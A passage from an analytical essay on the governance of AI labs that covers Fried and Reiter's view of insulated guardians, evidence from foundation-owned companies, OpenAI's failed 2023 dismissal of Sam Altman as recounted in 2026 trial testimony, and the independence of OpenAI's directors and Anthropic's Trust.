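Fried and Reiter call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot end the arrangement, and partly insulated if a large enough majority of investors can. They put Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI in the first group. Anthropic belongs in the second because of its failsafe, which they call a kill switch.

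OpenAI's investors have one power over the board. The holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the Foundation can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any 12-month period. But Fried and Reiter think this power has "little bite" because the Foundation names the replacements.

They prefer partial insulation because trustees who can lose their positions will probably avoid doing anything that most investors strongly oppose, so investors would rarely need to use the failsafe. Fried told Gioino that such guardians can push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far." The Trust's purposes also include stockholders' financial interests, so its trustees never have to ignore profit, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on questions of safety.

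This argument is mainly about protecting investors. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society, and they recognize that AI could threaten humanity. Like McDonnell and Rozenshtein, they doubt that caution at only one or two labs would help the public much.

The public has good reason to want guardians whom investors cannot dismiss. Suppose that holding back a model would cost investors $20 billion and spare other people $100 billion in harm. A guardian ought to hold it back, but this is also when investors would have the most reason to dismiss the guardian. If the safe choice were also the profitable one, the company would hardly need a guardian. If investors can dismiss guardians for costing them too much, the guardians may therefore never act in the cases where they are needed.

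Fried and Reiter reply that investors would probably not remove the trustees if humanity were really at risk, and might fear public criticism or government intervention if they did. Hart and Zingales's work partly supports this, because using the failsafe requires a collective decision, and shareholders give more weight to their conscience when they vote than when they sell. But people would usually still disagree about how dangerous a model was when the board had to decide, and investors with billions at stake could easily find an expert to reassure them.

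Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe makes it more likely that guardians will do too little. They also say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis. The failsafe may have restrained the trustees, but the company is also young, and its leaders may simply get along.

Fried and Reiter's paper predates Anthropic's IPO and the founder share. The founders now hold half of the general vote, so the failsafe may protect outside investors less than they assumed.

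### How much three companies can prove

Only three companies fit Fried and Reiter's definition. Only two of them have had fully insulated guardians, and both had a crisis. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 and soon took him back. Several safety-minded researchers then left, some to start competitors.

Two failures out of two is weak evidence of how often such boards fail. If each company had a one-in-three chance of a crisis, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that both had one. Ben & Jerry's also went 21 years before its public crisis, while OpenAI's came four years after it first took investors' money. Ordinary boards make disastrous decisions too, and Fried and Reiter do not measure how often. They plausibly doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis, but such directors might have caused different ones.

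A decision that fails may still have been right when the directors made it. Suppose a board thinks its chief executive is dangerously reckless and puts its chance of replacing him at 40%. If failure would make matters only slightly worse, the attempt may be worth making even though it will probably fail. Fried accepts part of this argument. He told Gioino he was not saying the OpenAI directors "did the wrong thing", only that in retrospect they had achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

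If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, Zinger would have gone on selling ice cream in the settlements under his license. By acting, they lost the chance to stop those sales later, which is a smaller setback than causing them would have been.

Still, the directors could have foreseen some of the trouble. Unilever controlled operations and chose the chief executive, so it had obvious ways to resist. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. A lab's board could reduce the risk of such a misunderstanding, without giving investors a failsafe, by working out who could reverse its decision before it acts.

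Fried and Reiter do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon, because the directors are new, rivals have caught up, and key engineers could continue a project elsewhere if the board abandoned it. They worry more about the distant future, because nobody can predict who will eventually replace the current directors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the ice cream company's board to fight its owner over sales in the West Bank.

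### The record of companies owned by foundations

If guardians who choose their own successors were dangerous in themselves, trouble should be common among companies that foundations control. An enterprise (or industrial) foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business, usually with a board that chooses its own members. These foundations are most common in northern Europe. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for well over a century, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In the United States, a charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey.

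Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people in charge do not share in the profits and no outsider can buy the company and replace them. Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, therefore thought it striking that so many were well established and highly successful.

The evidence on profit goes back decades. Among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those owned by foundations performed slightly better than others, as Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found. A wider study by Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, covered 296 listed companies from 2001 to 2020, of which foundations controlled 97. To count, a foundation had to be the largest owner and hold at least 20% of the votes. Schröder and Thomsen compared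 these companies with family-owned and investor-owned ones of similar size in the same industries, using two measures:

- Return on assets is a company's yearly earnings as a share of everything it owns.
- Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its assets. A high figure means that investors expect the company to use its assets well.

The foundation-owned companies did at least as well on both. Their share prices also responded better when they announced acquisitions, a common way for unsupervised managers to waste money.

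Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, replaced their managers less often and borrowed less. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment. This is nearly the opposite of the rashness that Fried and Reiter fear.

These studies cannot show that foundations caused the good results. A founder who gives a company to a foundation may already have built an unusually sound business, and ownership changes so rarely that researchers have few chances to compare a company before and after. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation ownership is financially competitive, not that it is better. They identified 237 listed companies under foundation control, but missing data reduced their sample to 97. Results from Germany show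 foundation-owned companies doing slightly worse than similar firms.

Foundations also paid for much of the research. The Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations helped fund the 2025 study. The 2018 article originally left out its funding from nine industrial foundations, which Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019). Thomsen's professorship is named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, as Sanders and Thomsen note in *Enterprise Foundation Law in a Comparative Perspective*. None of this makes the findings wrong, but confirmation by researchers without such ties would be valuable.

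### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk may not reassure

Fried and Reiter think these companies avoid severe conflict because their guardians want much the same thing as investors. The Hershey trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation both do more good when their companies earn more. The Hershey trust supports a school and its pupils with money from the company, so its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first objective is to give the company a stable basis. Its others are to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work, which all need a steady flow of money.

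A lab's mission can require its directors to sacrifice profit. If the safest course is to abandon a profitable model, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, however much investors lose. But like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake and can spend the proceeds on charity. Fried and Reiter agree that this may make its directors less willing to sacrifice profit, which is reassuring for investors but worrying for people who rely on the directors to stop a dangerous model.

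Fried and Reiter are right that Hershey's record does not show how guardians behave when mission and profit conflict. But research on foundation boards weakens one part of their argument. These boards choose their own successors, face no takeovers and have little personal stake in profit, yet they have generally been cautious owners. Freedom from accountability to investors is therefore not enough to make guardians reckless. The danger seems to come from combining that freedom with a mission that can conflict sharply with profit, and a lab cannot remove that conflict without giving up the reason for having guardians.

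Selling shares to the public may make the conflict harder to manage. In a separate sample of 369 foundation-owned companies, Schröder and Thomsen found that privately held ones invested more and were more profitable than listed ones. They suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings weakens the long-term commitment foundations provide. Anthropic has now accepted that pressure, and OpenAI is preparing to do the same.

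## Whether a board can overrule its chief executive

A board that cannot dismiss its chief executive has to bargain with him over everything else, including safety. OpenAI's is the only mission board at a leading AI lab publicly known to have tried to dismiss its chief executive. It fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but within five days the company had agreed to reinstate him, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving.

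Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which he lost at trial in May 2026. Witnesses testified under oath, but Musk's side selected exhibits to support its claims, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case.

### The board and its complaints

Six people sat on the nonprofit's board. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the board could act without Altman and Brockman only if the other four members all agreed.

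Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he thought this was impossible until several directors left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." The independent directors then asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear."

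Two independent directors, McCauley and Toner, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from social media. Altman answered that it was a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Murati that night, giving her less than a day to prepare.

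At noon on Friday, the board told Altman it was removing him as chief executive, and it published the news immediately. The announcement from OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had learned from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. He and several researchers resigned that day.

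By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that the company had estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and their unvested equity (stock they had been promised but would lose if they left too soon). Fan and Nguyen cite press reports from that Saturday that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, already wanted Altman back.

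On Sunday the board said it stood firmly by its decision. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella said publicly that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and members of his team.

On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures out of 700 employees that day. Field puts the eventual total at more than 750, and Gioino puts the staff at 770. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman four days earlier, also signed.

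Altman spent Tuesday negotiating his return and texting Microsoft's executives about who should join a new board. He proposed Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a board of those three, without a board seat for the time being. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

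### Trust, safety and conflicting accounts

Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Stokel-Walker recounts that the firm found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the firing. Altman had proposed both men as directors and had planned for Taylor to handle the investigation. That was an awkward start to an independent review, although Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

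The finding is closer to the former directors' accounts than it may seem. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors who are supposed to prevent a dangerous release have a safety problem if they cannot believe the chief executive, even when they have no concerns about a particular model.

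Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. But Sutskever, whose memo discussed the matter, admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

Altman denied being dishonest, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticized how the directors had handled his removal.

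Murati's role is the hardest to explain. She testified that Altman told different people opposite things, but that her concerns were "completely management related." She had supplied much of the case against him, and then she led the employees' letter. Toner said Murati would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not realize her support would do that.

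Sutskever and Toner also disagree about talks with Anthropic that weekend. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all. The idea was soon dropped after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has replied that she did not arrange the call with Anthropic and that the other directors did not favor a merger.

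### Why the board lost

Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could legally have outvoted him and kept Altman out, but doing so might soon have left OpenAI with no staff.

#### Equity

Employees were waiting for a share sale, which closed three months later. If the company collapsed, they would lose that sale and the value of the rest of their stock.

Employees who quit normally lose their unvested stock, which discourages them from leaving. Microsoft was willing to match that stock, which would have removed most of the loss. It estimated the cost at $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though some would have received far more than others, and there is no evidence that most signers knew the figure. Staying at OpenAI under the old board was therefore the riskier choice for an employee who thought mainly about money.

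Money does not explain everyone's behavior. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity. He said he reversed himself because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called the attempt to save it "a Hail Mary," according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He still benefited financially from OpenAI's survival, with a stake worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

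The board could have waited for the share sale to close before it acted. That would have spared employees the most immediate loss, but they would still have owned stock that investors valued partly because Altman was in charge, unless the company had paid them differently.

#### Dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's supercomputers, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on the chief executive. The terms of its first investment, in 2019, did give it approval rights over major decisions, including mergers. If those terms still applied, the directors could not have completed a merger with Anthropic without Microsoft's consent.

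Microsoft also had a license to use OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much of the same work. Google could have offered them jobs and computers, but not the models they had worked on at OpenAI. Asked at trial what would have happened if OpenAI had imploded, Nadella said the technology "all just doesn't disappear," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

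Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI," GeekWire reported, and that hiring the staff was not the outcome he preferred. He mainly wanted to stop them from joining a competitor. A director who had called him early with good reasons might have persuaded him to stay neutral, at the risk that he would warn Altman. But the call would not have removed the employees' option of moving to Microsoft. To remove it, OpenAI would have needed a narrower license, or an enforceable promise from Microsoft not to hire its staff in bulk.

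#### Silence about the reasons

The board could have helped its case most by explaining why it removed Altman. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation, and he wondered whether "jealousies" were involved. On Sunday the board added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but it still gave no example. Yet Murati texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive.

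Secrecy before the vote was sensible, given what Sutskever expected Altman to do. Afterwards, the directors may have had little they could safely publish. Sutskever had relied on Murati without checking her claims with the people involved. For example, the memo's claim that Altman had been forced out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran, came from Murati, who was repeating what a colleague had told her. Altman could have denied it or sued, and Murati would not vouch for the board's case in public.

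The accusations came out in detail at the 2026 trial, and Altman kept his job. That is only a rough indication of what would have happened if they had come out in 2023, because by 2026 he had a different board and two and a half more years of commercial success. If Murati had described her own experience to the staff in person that Friday afternoon, some of them would probably have hesitated to sign.

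#### Size and preparation

Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. His memo named people the directors might want to question, but he knew of no discussion about questioning them. The board had no successor who had committed to the job, and it appointed two interim chief executives in three days.

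It also had few resources. Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*. Microsoft, by contrast, could have its president and a team of lawyers set up a company over a weekend.

The board's small size made it easier to fire Altman but harder to sustain the decision. Sutskever thought the dismissal was feasible only because directors had left, and each additional member could have been another ally of Altman's. But a larger board might also have included someone who had managed a crisis like this one.

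The directors could have corrected much of this without changing any rule. They could have checked the evidence, secured a successor, and prepared an explanation for employees and Microsoft. This might have worked, though I am not confident that it would have. Success would have depended on winning over Murati, Nadella and several hundred engineers. If they had all still wanted Altman after hearing the reasons, the board's legal authority would not have been enough.

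### What each view makes of it

The failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive fits most easily with the view that mission boards are too weak. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats it as a victory for superstakeholders, in this case OpenAI's staff and Microsoft. The board's poor preparation weakens the example a little, because the failure of a well-planned dismissal would have been better evidence about mission boards in general.

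People who fear board capture point to how OpenAI chose its next directors. Altman helped pick the people who would supervise him, and he consulted Microsoft about them. Nadella acknowledged at trial that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. One of them was Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. None of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, and he said he had not thought safety was the problem.

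But neither Altman nor Microsoft got everything they wanted. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, stayed on. Summers joined even though Microsoft's president had called him "too risky." Altman called the terms "bullshit" but said he would accept them to save the company. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that OpenAI initially chose none of them, though one of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in 2024. This looks more like a settlement in which one side had most of the leverage than a complete takeover.

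Altman's side made a similar accusation against the directors. McCauley testified that she had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup." A merger led by Anthropic would have strengthened that accusation, because the board would have handed OpenAI to a competitor. But the directors gained no such power for themselves, and three of them lost their seats.

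The defense of the directors is that they did their job. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. He also said a board cannot accept the release of a model without a required safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts was true, but his general point is sound. If the directors honestly believed that Altman was misleading them, they had good reason to act, and the employees' reaction does not change that. The reaction does count against how they acted, since their duty of care included learning enough to make a sound decision.

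Fried and Reiter think the guardians overreached and set back their own cause. Some later events support them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. By the end of 2024, the company had disbanded the team that studied how to control very powerful AI and was dissolving Campbell's team. Gioino notes that when Sutskever and Murati later founded their own companies, neither set up mission guardians. But commercial pressure might have ended those safety teams anyway. Investors were also soon better off. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, so although the directors exposed investors to a large loss, they didn't cause a lasting one.

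The best evidence that the board overreached may be a remark that Sutskever attributed to Toner. He said that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, she replied that this would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit director can defend that position in principle, because the director's duty is to the mission and not to the company's survival. But destroying OpenAI in November 2023 would probably have sent its staff to Microsoft, where no board bound to the mission would have supervised them.

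### Who could threaten to leave in late 2026

The threat worked in 2023 because almost everyone could go to the same place, keep their pay and continue working on the same technology. Individual researchers now have more places to go. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, and Anthropic has far more money for hiring than it did then.

Moving the whole of OpenAI would be much harder. In May 2026 the company was worth more than ten times the $80 billion implied by the employees' share sale in early 2024. If pay and unvested equity had grown in proportion, matching them would cost over $250 billion. Microsoft is still an obvious destination, because the 2025 restructuring extended its rights to technology that OpenAI develops after reaching artificial general intelligence. But Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth some $230 billion at that valuation,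 and OpenAI would be worth very little without its employees. Microsoft would therefore have even more reason than in 2023 to want a quick settlement, whichever side it took.

A smaller walkout is therefore more plausible. If a few dozen senior researchers left with a dismissed chief executive, OpenAI would suffer, but a board with a good successor could probably survive their departure.

At Anthropic, the founders could threaten to leave together if the board dismissed Dario Amodei. But if five of the seven left and didn't return, the founder share would lapse, and they would lose their special vote over three board seats.

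Other employees at Anthropic have less to fear from a boardroom fight than OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's stock now trades publicly, so once they are free to sell, they do not need the company to arrange a sale, though a crisis could still lower the price. They could also look for work at Amazon or Google, which both supply Anthropic with computing. But a walkout to either would match the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 only if the new employer could let them keep working on Claude.

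## How independent the directors and trustees are

Three of the four directors who voted to fire Sam Altman in 2023 did not work for OpenAI and owned no equity in it. A board of his friends and business partners would probably not have held the vote.

The independence of a director or trustee depends on who picked them, what they stand to gain or lose, and whether they know enough to disagree with the managers. Someone can be independent in one of these ways but not another. A retired judge with no shares has nothing to gain from releasing a model early, but may not notice when an engineer leaves something out of a safety report. An AI researcher would be more likely to notice, but has probably worked for a lab or may want to.

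### The shared directors at OpenAI

In early September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had ten directors, and nine of them also sat on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). The exception was Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, filled that position in September.

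If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and six votes make a majority. To replace the PBC's directors, Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four other Foundation directors, all of whom also sit on the PBC's board.

The overlap creates less of a legal conflict in ordinary safety decisions, because directors on both boards must put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests. Their duties differ more on financial questions, where the nine should protect the charity's assets as Foundation directors but must also consider the other shareholders as PBC directors.

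OpenAI has reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its stake would be worth about $43 billion. If the shares came from the Foundation, the charity would bear the whole cost. If the company issued new shares, every owner's holding would lose about 5% of its value, and the Foundation's share of the cost would be roughly $10 billion. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said which it would do. The same nine people would be responsible for both the charity and the company, whose other owners would save about $33 billion if the charity paid.

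A smaller case arose in June 2026, when the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, but appear to have paid from their businesses. The cause may well deserve the Foundation's money, but a director who did not also sit on the PBC's board would have had more reason to ask why the PBC was not paying.

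The restructuring agreements deal with these divided loyalties mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must take a yearly course on their duties to each, taught by the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It would be more reassuring if the Foundation's board had its own lawyer for matters where the two organizations' interests differ. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the board has one.

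There is a good argument for having some directors sit on both the Foundation's and the PBC's boards. A Foundation board entirely of outsiders would learn about the company from managers with reasons to make things look good. Directors who also sit on the PBC's board see its budgets and plans and can question executives directly. They can also stop a bad decision themselves, without first replacing anyone.

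But directors can get this information without sitting on both boards. Under the agreements, Kolter has full rights to observe the PBC's meetings, so he can follow its directors' discussions without sharing responsibility for their decisions. OpenAI could give the same rights to more Foundation-only directors. Two or three shared directors would probably be enough to keep the boards working together.

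### Business ties on OpenAI's boards

Altman is the only OpenAI manager on either board. By the narrowest definition of independence, which asks only whether a director works for the company, everyone else qualifies. Not For Private Gain counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the energy company Helion and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences.
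- Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots using OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.
- David Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince runs the bank BNY. Both joined the boards in July 2026, and both banks are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

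All six sit on the PBC's board, where they hold two-thirds of the nine seats.

Some of these ties matter much more than others. BNY is a large bank that could buy AI from someone else, so Vince probably has little personal stake in when OpenAI releases its next model. Taylor's company, Sierra, sells products built on such models, so it might gain from an early release and suffer from a long delay. OpenAI can also favor or neglect a customer, so a director whose business depends on it has some reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive. No public evidence shows that any of these directors voted with their own business in mind.

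The agreements require a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but let the board decide whether an outside interest disqualifies one of its own members. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed who sat on the three committees that must consist entirely of independent directors, including the committees that set pay and handle nominations.

Excluding everyone with a business tie would rule out some people with useful experience, but OpenAI could find others like them at companies that are not its customers. People who run banks know how to manage serious risks under close regulation, and people who build products with AI know what it can do. OpenAI has kept its two specialists in AI safety, Kolter and Christiano, off the PBC's board. They have the expertise and independence to disagree, and can do so through a Foundation committee, but they are both part-time.

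### Who chose Anthropic's trustees

After a yearlong search, Anthropic's board chose the first five members of the Trust that was to supervise it, according to the company's 2023 announcement of the Trust. The trustees have chosen every new member since, and by July 2026 only one of the original five, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving, so the company now has less direct influence over who is a trustee.

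The trustees may be less free when they choose directors. In October 2026, loops pointed out that the Trust appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might require it to appoint directors in certain ways. Nobody had shown that the agreement did this, but outsiders could not rule it out.

The kind of person who becomes a trustee has also changed:

| Trustee | Background | Served |
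|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research organization | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of a global health charity | From 2023; left by July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, a charity in the effective altruism movement | From 2023; left by July 2026 |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | From 2023 |
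| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security research institute | From June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former justice of California's supreme court | Early 2026 to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | From July 2026 |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | From October 2026 |

Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left the Trust for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. None of the four trustees in office at the end of October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. Yet Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that month, lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

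The change is real but smaller than that remark may suggest. Christiano was the only technical safety researcher among the first five, although Matheny had worked on risks from new technologies and the effective altruism movement has long supported AI safety research. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes judgment about people more than skill in machine learning. Bernanke has supervised banks whose managers knew far more about their risks than he did, which is useful experience for a trustee.

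The current trustees would find it harder to judge a deep disagreement about safety. Suppose Anthropic's researchers said a model had passed its tests, and a former employee told the trustees that the tests were badly designed. Christiano could have read the tests and formed his own opinion. The current trustees would need someone to explain them, and the most convenient experts work for Anthropic. The trustees could hire outside advisers, but would have to do so before they knew whether the complaint was serious. Appointing a safety researcher to the fifth trustee's seat, which was vacant when the company went public, would be a simple improvement.

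### What the trustees stand to gain

Anthropic pays its trustees only for their time and service, and it did not say how much when it announced Bernanke's appointment. A modest fee is unlikely to sway a former central banker. A trustee who came to rely on a large fee would have a reason to seek another one-year term, but the other trustees would decide whether to grant it, not the company's managers.

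The prospect of a job at the company could influence a trustee much more than the fee. In August 2026 Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn reports. While Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust chose Bernanke and at least one member of Anthropic's board. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was seeking the executive job at the time, and the company had obvious reasons to want someone with his experience in law and foreign affairs. But the other trustees now know that a trustee can move straight into a senior job at the company. A trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason to please management and, because executives at technology companies usually receive stock, an indirect interest in the share price.

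Governments often make officials wait a year or two before working for a company they regulated. A similar rule for trustees would remove most of this problem. It might deter some candidates, but mainly those considering a job at Anthropic.

Stubbs came to the Trust from Harvard, one of Anthropic's customers. As senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped to secure access to Claude and other models for its members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The faculty's dean announced his departure from that role less than three weeks before Anthropic announced his appointment, but he remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI. His committee seat is more awkward for Harvard, which may take his advice about a company he helps to supervise, than for the Trust.

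Two other trustees, Shah and Fontaine, run nonprofits. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund that will donate to philanthropic organizations. A grant from the fund to a trustee's employer would create a conflict of interest even if the trustee never owned shares. Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 to avoid even possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on important decisions, and Bernanke is to help with the company's economic research. They learn about the company through this work, but it may also make them less willing to criticize, because a trustee who helped shape a decision will find it harder to blame the directors for it later.

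### When the Trust filled its seats

Independent trustees can supervise a company only if they use their power to appoint directors. From 2023, the Trust could choose one of Anthropic's directors, but it did not do so until May 2024, when it picked Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025.

By then the Trust may already have had the right to a majority. Under an earlier charter, its final increase, to three of five seats, depended partly on fundraising. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a provision that started a countdown once the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. A comment on the post put the total at $13.7 billion by November 2024. The Trust could probably have chosen a third director by some point in 2025. The exact date depends on when the directors made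 that determination, which gave them some control over when they could lose their majority.

The Trust chose Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, in February 2026, the month it gained the right to fill four of the seven board seats. In April it filled the fourth seat with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving the directors it had elected a majority for the first time. The majority lasted only a few weeks because Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops, who suspected that Kreps had left because of a conflict of interest.

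The best excuse for these delays, which the Trust's defenders give, is that a careful search takes time. A hurried choice could do more harm than a vacancy, because a director with poor judgment might stay for years. The Trust also filled its fourth seat in only about two months.

This defense is weaker for the longer gaps. After Matheny and Christiano left, the Trust went more than a year without adding a trustee, and for much of that time only three people were available to look for directors. When Kreps resigned, the trustees had just finished two searches and could have approached a candidate they had already considered. Five months is not unusual for a board search, but the company was preparing for its IPO during that time.

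#### How one vacancy could decide a vote

Suppose Anthropic's board had voted in September 2026 on whether to delay a profitable model for three months of extra testing. In this example, the three directors chosen by the Trust vote for the delay and the other three vote against it: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

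Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei could break the tie, and the company would release the model. If the Trust had filled its fourth seat with someone who also favored the delay, the vote would have been four to three for delay, and the company would have held the model back.

In a vote to dismiss him, his conflict of interest would have stopped him from breaking a tie. But a motion with three votes on each side fails, so he would have kept his job unless the conflict also stopped him from casting his ordinary vote.

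Real directors may not divide this way, and either Amodei might well support a delay. The trustees could also have ended the deadlock by appointing a seventh director, if they had a candidate ready and nobody contested the choice.

Anthropic replaced that charter at its IPO. Zinner describes how the new charter divides the seats but does not mention ties, so it is unclear whether the chief executive still has the deciding vote. The Trust may also have filled the empty seat since October. If the tie-breaking rule remains, Anthropic could make it safer by suspending it whenever one of the Trust's seats is vacant. A tied proposal would then fail, although that would still favor whichever side wanted no change.

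## Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI has reorganized itself twice since its founding, and Anthropic replaced its charter at its IPO. A board's written powers are therefore a poor guide to what it will be able to do later, unless someone other than the people it restrains can block changes to those powers.

### OpenAI's changes from 2015 to 2025

The directors of the nonprofit that OpenAI's founders set up in 2015 could amend many of its rules themselves, within the limits of charity law.

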